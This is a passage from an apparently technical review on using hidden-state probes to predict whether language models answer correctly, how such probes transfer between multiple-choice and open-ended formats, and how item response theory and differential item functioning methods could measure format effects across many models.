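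*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a typical probe, which reads the last token of an arithmetic prompt and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers trained it on 2,000 problems, 1,600 of which the model had solved, and chose a layer by five-fold cross-validation. Layer 25 had the highest AUROC, 0.93, which is slightly optimistic because the same problems were used to choose the layer.

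Question format affects where in an answer a probe should read the model's internal state. In a multiple-choice answer, the obvious place is the letter. A free-text answer may sit in the middle of a sentence, so Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for the exact answer tokens, which are the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, probes detected errors best at those tokens.

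Once a model has reasoned through a problem, it is hard to find a point where it has not already answered. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first read solutions to logic problems up to the line that announces the final answer. In 56% of them, the model had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe at that point may be checking an answer the model has already stated rather than predicting one.

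The labels differ too, because open-ended answers need a judge. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short-answer questions with three kinds of automatic label. Labels from a language model gave higher AUROC than labels based on word overlap. A few hundred labelled answers gave most of the benefit.

Srey and colleagues also asked for different amounts of reasoning on two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy did not fall, but probes generally did worst when the model wrote a one-sentence explanation before answering. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. The researchers suspect that short explanations add stock phrases that carry little information about correctness. However, the probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* did almost equally well with thinking on and off.

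Finally, the test questions must not appear in the probe's training data. This is easy to get wrong when a model answers each question several times, because splitting the answers at random puts answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. Kirin reports that a similar mistake inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

### What hidden states add to the visible output

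A probe with a high AUROC may only be repeating what the answer's text and token probabilities already reveal. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add. They combined everything else they had into one baseline: the answer, its form and wording, token probabilities, agreement among samples, and the prompt. They then added the probe's score and recorded the gain:

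$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{probe}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

Both tasks were about cybersecurity. In the open-ended task, the model received the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its catalogue number; in the other task, it answered multiple-choice questions. The probe read a layer 70% of the way through the model. It averaged over the tokens of the catalogue number in the open-ended task and used the answer letter in multiple choice.

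| Model and task | Probe alone | Baseline | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states alone detected errors better in the open-ended task than in multiple choice, but adding them to the baseline improved detection far less there. Much of this is a ceiling effect, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and a baseline of 0.989 leaves room for a gain of only 0.011. The gains differ much less between tasks when measured as a share of the available room. For Qwen, they are 14% in the open-ended task and 16% in multiple choice. For Llama, they are 14% and 24%.

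The open-ended baseline was so strong because the task counted a response as wrong only if it contained a catalogue number that does not exist. A real number for the wrong technique counted as correct. The same numbers could also appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the catalogue numbers in the response reached 0.983.

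The results show that a probe can do well alone yet add little. Because the two tasks differ in their questions and in what counts as an error, as well as in format, the results don't show that multiple choice makes hidden states more useful.

The gain from hidden states also depends on how much of the output the baseline includes. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and its gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li, Ma and Wang added the full response to the baseline. Qwen mostly gave just a letter, and its gain hardly changed. The classifier also mattered. With a small neural network instead of the linear probe, Qwen's multiple-choice gain fell to 0.005, which was not clearly above zero.

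### Visible features as a rival explanation

In some open-ended tasks, simple features of the text predict correctness better than a probe does. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and had two language models grade them. Ten visible features, such as the answer's length and completeness, predicted the grades of a 4-billion-parameter model's conclusions with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading. The probe reached 0.818, and adding it to the text features did not improve the prediction. The models' mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be recognized from the text alone.

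Grading by keyword overlap, which produced poor labels, hid this result. With those labels, the probe scored 0.856 and the visible features scored 0.870. Keyword overlap partly rewards the form of an answer, much as word-overlap rules can penalise length.

Villuri and colleagues then turned the same arguments into a verification task. The model received the premises and a proposed conclusion and answered yes or no, so a probe could not exploit the answer's length or style. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were false. Its answers therefore did not distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but a probe of its internal states did, with an AUROC of 0.964.

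Much of that information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without any training. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe did only slightly better than the score difference, at 0.989 compared with 0.980.

Probes can still use shortcuts in the verification format, because a false conclusion can look odd by itself. Without the premises, a probe still scored 0.817. The clearest evidence that the hidden states reflect the argument comes from false conclusions that keep the same words but swap who did what to whom. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

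The probe's target also differed between the two tasks. In the writing task, the probe predicted whether the model's own answer was right. In the verification task, it predicted whether a supplied conclusion was valid. For verification, the two targets would be the same only if the model always said yes, so a probe that predicts validity will not necessarily find the model's mistakes.

Question difficulty is another rival explanation in every format. A score that follows difficulty alone can predict errors well, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists difficulty, the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer as predictors of a correctness label.

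Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested how much of a probe's performance question difficulty could explain. They kept the correctness labels of the model's answers but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so only the questions could predict the labels. A model fine-tuned on this data did about as well as an ordinary probe trained on the real answers. On open-ended MMLU questions, a classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the probe, although it had no access to the model's hidden states.

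Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Kirin made this comparison with a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. Across different questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, versus 0.681 for a baseline that used token probabilities and facts about the question. But when one answer to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

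So the probe detected more than difficulty, but it may have detected only information that was already visible in the text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer 75% of the time.

### Training in one format and testing in another

If probes read the same property in two formats, a probe trained in one format should also work in the other. Let $A_{f \to g}$ be the AUROC of a probe trained in format $f$ and tested in format $g$. This score should be compared with $A_{g \to g}$, the AUROC of a probe trained and tested in format $g$, because a low $A_{f \to g}$ could otherwise just mean that errors are hard to detect in format $g$.

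Kapoor and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, using MMLU in both formats and six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder, and the ordinary probe transferred poorly in that direction. A likely reason is that a probe trained on multiple choice can use the list of options, which open-ended questions lack. A probe trained on open-ended answers has to rely on the question and the answer, which are present in both formats.

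A different method did transfer. It adds small trainable components to the model and has the model say in words whether each answer is correct. When trained on multiple choice, this method did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended questions. Because the training changes the hidden states, this result shows that the model can learn a judgement that transfers, but not that the original model already represented correctness the same way in both formats.

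Srey and colleagues made a broader comparison, using seven datasets grouped into short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On average, probes did best on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, worse on other datasets in the same format, and worst on datasets in other formats. The same-format result shows how much performance drops when the dataset changes but the format doesn't. The further drop across formats suggests that format matters, although the groups also differ in the kind of thinking they require.

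Probes on raw hidden states lost much of their advantage when the format changed. Probes on simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, transferred better. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, presumably because they learned more quirks of their training data. Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to factual claims in long texts. The best probes were competitive with methods that need several samples, but in some subject areas probes performed close to chance.

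Li, Ma and Wang describe a similar earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues, whose probes generalised across datasets only slightly better than a baseline that used the model's output scores.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had more success with probes trained on simple true and false statements, such as facts about cities and chemical elements. The probes worked on questions put to Llama-3.1-8B from both multiple-choice MMLU and open-ended TriviaQA. On MMLU, they outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself, so a probe trained in the test format does not always perform best.

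For MMLU, however, the researchers supplied one right and one wrong answer to each question, so the test measured whether the probe could recognise a true answer, not whether it could detect the model's own mistakes. On TriviaQA, the probe classified answers the model had written, and the benefit was moderate. Of the answers it accepted, 64% were correct, compared with 55% of all sampled answers.

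Changing the format a prompt requests for a model's reasoning can also make predictions from its hidden states less accurate. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and predicted from the hidden states near the end whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.87. When the prompt no longer prescribed a layout, the same predictor's AUROC fell to 0.60, even though the model still numbered its steps in about two-thirds of its solutions. The AUROC fell less, to 0.73, on a harder set of mathematics problems.

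A second kind of probe, trained to recognise which step the model had reached, still worked after the layout changed, with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.93. The hidden states were therefore still similar enough for some information to carry over. Finding out whether the information about correctness was lost or encoded differently would require training a correctness predictor on the free-form solutions.

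A probe trained on both formats together can score well by recognising the format rather than whether the answer is correct. Suppose that half the answers are multiple choice, with 80% correct, and half are open-ended, with 50% correct. A probe that recognises only the format will have an AUROC of 0.66 on the mixture and 0.5 within each format. Results for a pooled probe are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report each format separately.

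### What failed transfer leaves open

A probe can fail in a new format even when the hidden states there separate right from wrong answers very well. Suppose that in the new format, right and wrong answers lie two standard deviations apart along some direction, with equal noise in all directions. A probe trained in that format will have an AUROC of 0.92. A probe from another format, whose own direction is at an angle $\theta$ to this one, will have

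$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. At 60 degrees this gives 0.76, and at 85 degrees 0.55, barely above chance. The information is the same in all three cases.

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, ranking wrong answers above right ones. Yet a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA one. From the transfer test alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model did not represent correctness on HaluEval.

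A probe can also transfer badly because the signal it learned from was too weak. Kirin's model runs its layers four times for each token. A probe trained to rank answers on the first pass did much worse on the fourth than a probe trained there, but one trained on the fourth pass did nearly as well on the first as the first pass's own probe. Kirin's explanation is that both passes store the information along largely the same direction, and that the faint signal on the first pass makes that direction hard to estimate.

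Testing probes in both directions between two tasks can help show whether a probe fails to transfer because its signal is weak or because it relies on something specific to its training task. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses probes to predict how a model will judge its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, where the model classifies how two sentences are related, scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the MNLI probe. A weak signal cannot explain this failure, since the TriviaQA probe scored higher on its own task than the MNLI probe did on MNLI. The TriviaQA probe more likely relied on something specific to trivia questions.

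Small additions to the prompt can improve how well a probe transfers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that one probe trained on arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained only the statement, but its AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompt also told the model to assess the statement's truth. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports better transfer between conversations with different structures when each ended with the same phrase, which asked the model to think about truth and lies. The added words may have prompted the model to compute something new, so these results do not show that the hidden states contained the same information without them.

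Successful transfer shows that one direction separates right from wrong answers in both formats, but that direction might track difficulty or answer length, which can predict errors in both. The probe's probabilities may also be miscalibrated in the new format. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on factual questions still ranked answers usefully on a mathematics test, but its probabilities no longer matched the rate of correct answers. Such a probe needs recalibrating in the new format, which is a much smaller problem than finding a new direction.

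### Swapping hidden states between prompts

Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answers change.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, used two versions of the same multiple-choice question, one asking the model to select the correct option and the other asking it to identify the incorrect ones. They added a token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt. In the middle layers, the hidden states at this token differed clearly between the two versions. The researchers then copied the state from one version into the other and let the model answer.

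On Chinese medical exam questions, the swap raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.3% when selecting and from 74.4% to 77.5% when eliminating. The overlap between the sets of questions it answered correctly in the two versions grew from 78.1% to 81.6%. Accuracy rose in both directions, so the swap did more than transfer the better prompt's answers. Replacing the state with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more, so the content of the swapped state mattered.

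Changing the instruction can alter hidden states in ways that affect the answer, even when the question, the options and the answer key stay the same. A probe trained on one version of the prompt may depend partly on those differences. Gao and colleagues swapped states only between multiple-choice prompts, and they measured answers rather than confidence. Swapping states between a multiple-choice prompt and an open-ended one would be harder to interpret, because the swapped state could carry information about the options into a prompt that does not list them.

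## How differential item functioning detects format effects

Testing whether a probe transfers between formats gives results for one model at a time. Educational testers, who usually have thousands of test-takers, check whether a question works differently for two groups by comparing only people who are equally good at what the test measures. Researchers can use the same method, with many language models as the test-takers, to see how a format changes the answers to each question or the confidence in those answers.

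### Item response theory

The method rests on item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer from one property of the test-taker and a few properties of the question, or item. The high-jump comparison earlier used its simplest form, in which an item has only a difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a slope:

$$P(X_{ij} = 1 \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

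Here $X_{ij}$ is 1 if respondent $j$ answers item $i$ correctly, and $\theta_j$ is the respondent's ability. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The slope $a_i$, also called the item's discrimination, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. The quantity $a_i(\theta_j - b_i)$ is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by 2.72.

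Multiple-choice items often need a third parameter, $c_i$, the chance that a guess succeeds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an interpretation that matches the earlier guessing model, except that the probability of knowing the answer rises with ability along the curve above.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people in different groups with about the same knowledge and skill perform substantially differently on a question. This definition comes from *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), a guide to the practice of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. In item response theory, DIF means that the item has a different curve for each group. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for a reference group and two invented comparison groups.

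| Ability $\theta$ | Reference group ($a=1$, $b=0$) | Uniform DIF ($a=1$, $b=1$) | Non-uniform DIF ($a=2$, $b=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |

With uniform DIF, the item is harder for the comparison group, whose odds of answering correctly are lower by a factor of 2.72 at every level of ability. With non-uniform DIF, the size of the gap depends on ability. In the table, the gap also changes direction, so the item is harder for the group's weak members and easier for its strong ones.

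The groups compared in a DIF analysis have to differ in something other than ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) split students at the median ability and then looked for DIF between the two halves while controlling for that same ability. It reported a shift of 76.61 logits for one exam question. No real question has a shift that large, and the regression probably failed because group and ability carried nearly the same information.

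A question can show DIF without being unfair. Zieky's example is a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on the total score mostly matches them on algebra, so the geometry questions may show DIF simply because the groups differ in geometry.

### Format shift is not DIF

Suppose every question exists in two formats $f$. Each version can have its own slope and difficulty:

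$$\text{log-odds of success} = a_{if}\,(\theta_j - b_{if})$$

Removing the answer options may change the difficulty, $b$, of every question by the same amount or by different amounts. It may also change the discrimination, $a$, which is how strongly success depends on ability. Because these changes in the item affect every respondent alike, they are not DIF in the usual sense, and "format shift" is a better name.

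A change of format produces DIF only when it changes item difficulty by different amounts for different groups of models. If removing the answer options makes items 0.5 logits harder for one family of models and 1.0 logits harder for another, the second family's estimated ability relative to the first will be half a logit lower on the open-ended test than on the multiple-choice test.

The calculations for DIF also work for format shift, as long as the groups are defined to match. Michaelides (2008), in *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*, took a similar approach to questions that appear in two years' exams, treating the two student cohorts as the groups. To study format, a researcher can treat the multiple-choice answers as one group and the open-ended answers as the other.

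### Gender, format and difficulty in school tests

The best-documented case of DIF by format concerns gender. Shear (2023), in *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats*, analysed about 24.5 million answers from 680,165 students in 35 countries, who took the mathematics and reading tests of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in 2009, 2012 and 2015. For the American data, he first estimated DIF for each question with the model

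$$\text{log-odds of success} = \theta_p + \gamma F_p - \xi_i + \zeta_i F_p$$

where $F_p$ is 1 for girls and −1 for boys. The term $\gamma$ absorbs the overall gap between girls and boys, $\xi_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $2\zeta_i$ is its DIF. A further model then tested directly whether DIF depended on format.

In the United States, open-ended questions favoured girls by an average of 0.05 logits, and multiple-choice questions favoured boys by 0.06. Individual open-ended questions ranged from 0.80 logits in the boys' favour to 0.88 in the girls'. ETS treats anything below about 0.43 logits as negligible, so a routine check would not flag a question for a difference as small as these averages.

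Small differences in the same direction add up over a whole test. Shear estimated how far the gap between girls and boys would move if a test changed from all multiple choice to all open-ended. Across countries and years, the average shift was 0.07 standard deviations in the girls' favour in mathematics and 0.16 in reading. The shift favoured girls in all 105 estimates for reading and in 98 of the 105 for mathematics. In 2015, boys led in mathematics by about 0.08 standard deviations across OECD countries, so the choice of format could remove most of that lead.

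Reardon, Kalogrides and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between Test Item Format and Gender Achievement Gaps*, found an effect in the same direction in the scores of roughly 8 million American pupils. Format explained about a quarter of the variation between states in the gap between boys' and girls' scores.

The cause is unsettled. The format differences Shear found remained after he controlled for difficulty and for the content and skills that PISA records for each question. Boys left more questions blank, especially open-ended ones, but filling the blanks with each question's most common result reduced the effect in reading without eliminating it and left it about the same in mathematics. The two formats were also used for different questions, so some unrecorded feature of those questions could be responsible. And because the model forces the DIF values to sum to zero, it can't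 distinguish an advantage for boys on multiple-choice questions from an advantage for girls on open-ended ones.

A change of format can make questions much harder while producing little DIF. *Navigating Difficulty* (Chalén Donayre, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, analyzed the 2018 PISA mathematics answers of 3,122 students. For students of the same ability and gender, an open-ended question was 1.09 logits harder than a multiple-choice one, enough to lower a 75% chance of success to about 50%. The gender DIF was small, since this shift was only slightly larger for boys than for girls.

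Although the gap between formats was 1.09 logits, format explained only 11.5% of the differences in difficulty between questions, because the questions varied so much for other reasons. Difficulty had three times the variance among open-ended questions as among multiple-choice ones, and the hardest questions had no multiple-choice counterpart. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what test-writers choose to ask without options. Converting questions from one format to the other, as Mee and colleagues did with medical students, avoids that problem.

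### DIF methods applied to language models

According to the systematic review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the use of item response theory to find DIF between model families is still at an early stage. More recent work shows that the calculations are feasible, but it concerns translation and model families rather than question format.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. To put these estimates on one scale, they took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages and assumed that these questions were equally difficult in every language. They then tested whether each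 remaining question was harder or easier than its English original.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed a significant shift. The mean shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. The MMLU share varied by language from 21% to 69% and was highest in Swahili.

The difference between the two percentages can't be attributed to format, even though MGSM is open-ended and MMLU is multiple choice. The two tests also cover different subjects and different sets of languages, and no question appears in both formats. In the terms used above, the study measures a shift caused by translation, because the same models answer in every language.

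The closest example of DIF between groups of models is *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026). Zheng and Yang looked for questions that favoured one model family, such as Llama or Qwen, over equally able models from other families, then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF. The overall ranking hardly changed. But when two models from different families were within one percentage point of each other, their order reversed in 31% to 47% of cases on four of five benchmarks. Rescoring on random sets of the same number of questions reversed 11% to 25%. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

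Adding format to such an analysis would be straightforward in principle. Researchers would give every model both versions of each question and test whether the gap between model families changes with the format, as Shear did for the gap between girls and boys.

### A worked example with confidence

Holland and Thayer's *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986) described how to test for DIF with a method medical researchers had developed to study disease. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure needs only counts, so it can be used with confident and unconfident answers as easily as with right and wrong ones.

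In this example, which uses invented counts, a researcher gives the multiple-choice version of one question to 100 models and the open-ended version to another 100. An answer counts as confident if its score is at least 0.8. The researcher also sorts all 200 models into two ability levels, or strata, using a separate test that has the same format for every model.

| Ability | Format | Confident | Not confident |
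|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Multiple choice | 30 | 20 |
| Low | Open-ended | 15 | 35 |
| High | Multiple choice | 45 | 5 |
| High | Open-ended | 35 | 15 |

In each stratum $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the confident and unconfident multiple-choice answers, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the same for open-ended answers, and $T_s$ the total. The common odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / T_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / T_s} = \frac{10.5 + 6.75}{3.0 + 1.75} = 3.63$$

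Among models of similar ability, the odds of a confident answer are 3.63 times as high with answer options as without. The ratio is 3.50 in the low-ability stratum and 3.86 in the high-ability stratum, which is close enough to suggest a uniform effect.

ETS reports such results on its delta scale, where

$$-2.35 \ln(3.63) = -3.03$$

A negative value means that the item is harder for the group under study, which here means that open-ended answers are less likely to be confident. ETS calls an effect large if it is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.0. With these counts, the 95% interval runs from about −4.6 to −1.5, so the effect counts as large. However, these thresholds come from tests of people's knowledge, and nobody has established what counts as a large effect for a model's confidence.

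A difference in averages is easier to picture. Without options, confident answers are 30 percentage points less common in the low stratum and 20 points less common in the high one. Weighting the two strata equally gives an average difference of 25 points. Testers use this kind of weighted difference for items with more than two possible scores. It would also work on raw confidence scores without the 0.8 cut-off, which is useful because a cut-off can fall in the middle of one format's scores and near the edge of the other's.

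Matching on ability can reverse a conclusion, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose the percentages in the table stay the same, but the researcher gives the multiple-choice version to 90 weak models and 10 strong ones, and the open-ended version to 10 weak models and 90 strong ones. Then 63% of the multiple-choice answers are confident, compared with 66% of the open-ended answers. Options therefore appear to lower confidence slightly, although they raise it at both levels of ability.

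The common odds ratio can also hide an effect. If options raised confidence among weak models and lowered it among strong ones, the ratio could be close to 1. Looking at each stratum, or fitting a regression that lets the effect of format vary with ability, can reveal this non-uniform DIF.

This doesn't show that confidence is too high in multiple choice, because accuracy may be higher too. For example, if 30 and 45 of the multiple-choice answers were correct, and 15 and 35 of the open-ended ones, the odds ratio for correctness would also be 3.63, and the extra confidence would match the extra accuracy.

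### What to match on

The example assumes a separate test of ability. Without one, a researcher has to match models by their accuracy on the questions being studied, and that accuracy changes with the format.

In the earlier guessing model, a language model that knows 60% of the answers scores 60% on open-ended questions and 70% on multiple-choice questions. If we match answers on accuracy in their own format, we compare that model's multiple-choice answers with the open-ended answers of a model that knows 70%. This tests whether confidence follows accuracy equally well in both formats. Matching on knowledge tests whether the same knowledge produces more confidence in one format than in the other. Perfectly calibrated models would show a format effect only when matched on knowledge.

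Matching on a score from a single format is also not neutral, because multiple-choice scores count skill at eliminating options as part of ability and open-ended scores do not. Human testing has the same problem. In *Detecting Gender-Based Differential Item Functioning on a Constructed-Response Science Test*, Hamilton (1999) says the main difficulty with many open-ended tests is the lack of a reliable and appropriate measure of ability. She tried several combinations of matching variables and interviewed students about their answers.

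Matching on more abilities leaves less DIF to find. Zheng and Yang adjusted for up to 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark, and caution that the remaining DIF may still include real differences in capability. In studies of format, adjusting for too much is at least as serious a risk. If one of those dimensions is skill at multiple choice, matching on it removes the effect that the researcher is looking for.

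The two groups' scores must also overlap. *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* (Pommerich, Spray and Parshall, 1995) studies partial overlap. In the Mantel–Haenszel formula, a stratum with answers in only one format adds nothing to either sum. If the open-ended version is so hard that few models reach the upper strata, the result will apply only to weak models.

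### The same models in both formats

A researcher would normally give both versions of a question to the same models, so that each model serves as its own match. Testers can rarely do this with people, because a student remembers the question, while a model with fixed weights does not remember it between separate sessions.

The counts in the example no longer contain all the evidence. Imagine that they come from 100 models, each of which answered both versions. Models that are confident in both versions, or in neither, say nothing about the effect of format. If $m$ models are confident only without the options, the table implies that $m + 25$ are confident only with them. The odds ratio for pairs is

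$$\frac{m + 25}{m}$$

If a model's two answers are unrelated within each stratum, $m$ will average 9.5 and the ratio will again be 3.63. If $m$ is only 3, the ratio is 9.3. The same table can therefore result from a much more consistent effect, which researchers can detect only with the paired answers.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies tests of this type to models that answered the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, to see whether the language affected which items a model would answer. The paper does not call the results DIF, because the tests do not adjust for an underlying trait. For the same reason, it would be better not to call the results of a paired comparison of formats DIF.

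Item response models also assume local independence, meaning that once ability is known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Pairs such as two versions of "What is the capital of Australia?" violate this assumption, because a model that happens to have learned the fact will probably get both right. An analysis that treats them as separate items will count some evidence twice and overstate its precision.

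### Few models, many relatives

Item response theory needs many respondents to estimate an item well, but benchmarks have thousands of questions and often only tens or hundreds of models answering them. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The older estimation methods could become too slow on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable results for individual items when there were few models or their abilities were far from a bell curve. A finding of DIF is a claim about an individual item, so unreliable item estimates affect it directly.

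Asking the same model a hundred times doesn't help much. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries may reduce noise in a model's answers but do not add respondents.

Adding related models helps little. Many public models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models and share their quirks. If the 200 models in the example were 20 distinct models, each in ten nearly identical versions, the standard error would be roughly three times as large, and an odds ratio of 3.63 would no longer be distinguishable from 1. Zheng and Yang reduced this problem by keeping at most five versions per owner and family. They also divided the owners into two halves, used one half's models to choose the low-DIF questions, and scored the other half's models on those questions, so that no owner's models influenced the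 choice of questions used to score them. The models still aren't independent, because different owners often start from the same base model.

### Questions that stay put

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so a shift that affects all questions can be attributed to either one. If every slope is 1 and removing the options lowers every log-odds by one logit, the models may have become less able by 1 or the questions harder by 1. The data fit both descriptions equally well. Dhar and colleagues let difficulty vary between languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead assumes that a translated question is exactly as hard as the original and attributes any change to the model's ability in that language.

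Testers use anchor items, which are questions they assume work the same way in both groups. Suppose removing the answer options makes four questions 1 logit harder and a fifth question 2 logits harder.

| Assumption | Shift in questions 1–4 | Shift in question 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts average zero | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Question 1 is the anchor | 0 | 1 |
| Question 5 is the anchor | −1 | 0 |

The fifth question moves one logit more than the others in every row. We can establish only that difference from the answers, and which questions count as having moved depends on the anchor.

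Anchors are hard to find when testing for format effects because every question in the comparison changes format. Extra questions that all models answer in the same format can serve as anchors, provided that the format of the other questions does not affect performance on the extra ones. This is easy to ensure with language models because researchers can ask each question in a separate session.

Otherwise, researchers must choose anchors from the data. ETS first removes questions that show high DIF and then matches people on the rest, a step called purification. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that purification improves detection when DIF runs mostly in one direction but can worsen detection when DIF is balanced. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that purification does not guarantee valid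 p-values or confidence intervals. Purification also fails when a format change affects every question, as removing the options may well do.

### Option probabilities as responses

Scoring multiple-choice answers only as right or wrong, or as confident or not, discards most of the information in a model's response. Two recent methods instead use the probability the model assigns to each option.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, start from the nominal response model, which gives every option its own curve. An attractive distractor may appeal most to models with partial knowledge and lose its appeal as ability rises. To this they add features of the model that answers. Leaving out one component, the probability that model $j$ gives to option $k$ of question $i$ is

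$$p_{jik} = \frac{\exp\bigl[s_j\,(a_{ik}\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk})\bigr]}{\sum_{k'} \exp\bigl[s_j\,(a_{ik'}\theta_j + c_{ik'} + \delta_{jk'})\bigr]}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the option's general appeal, $a_{ik}$ describes how that appeal changes with ability, and $\delta_{jk}$ is the model's preference for a position in the list. The formula omits one component, a fallback pattern that the model follows when a question is too hard for it.

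The sharpness $s_j$ matters most for confidence because it makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. In the earlier example, a model gave its four options probabilities of 0.25, 0.05, 0.65 and 0.05. Doubling its sharpness would raise its confidence in Canberra from 0.65 to 0.86, although its ability would be unchanged. The method can separate sharpness from ability because, when a model favours a wrong option, greater sharpness raises that option's probability and greater ability lowers it.

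Fei and colleagues fitted the full model to 189 language models and 31,554 questions, with reasoning switched off. It predicted held-out right and wrong answers with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the best model that used only correctness. Ability estimates based on wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those based on all the data. But the method gives each language model a single sharpness value for all questions, so it does not describe a model that is overconfident about history and cautious about chemistry. It also needs a list of answer options, so it does not work for open-ended questions.

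Takayama and Shimizu's method could reach further. They take the probability $q$ that a model gives to the correct option and treat it as a fractional response, a score anywhere between 0 and 1 in place of right or wrong. If $\mu$ is the success rate predicted by the two-parameter formula, the fit minimises

$$-\sum \bigl[\,q \log \mu + (1-q)\log(1-\mu)\,\bigr]$$

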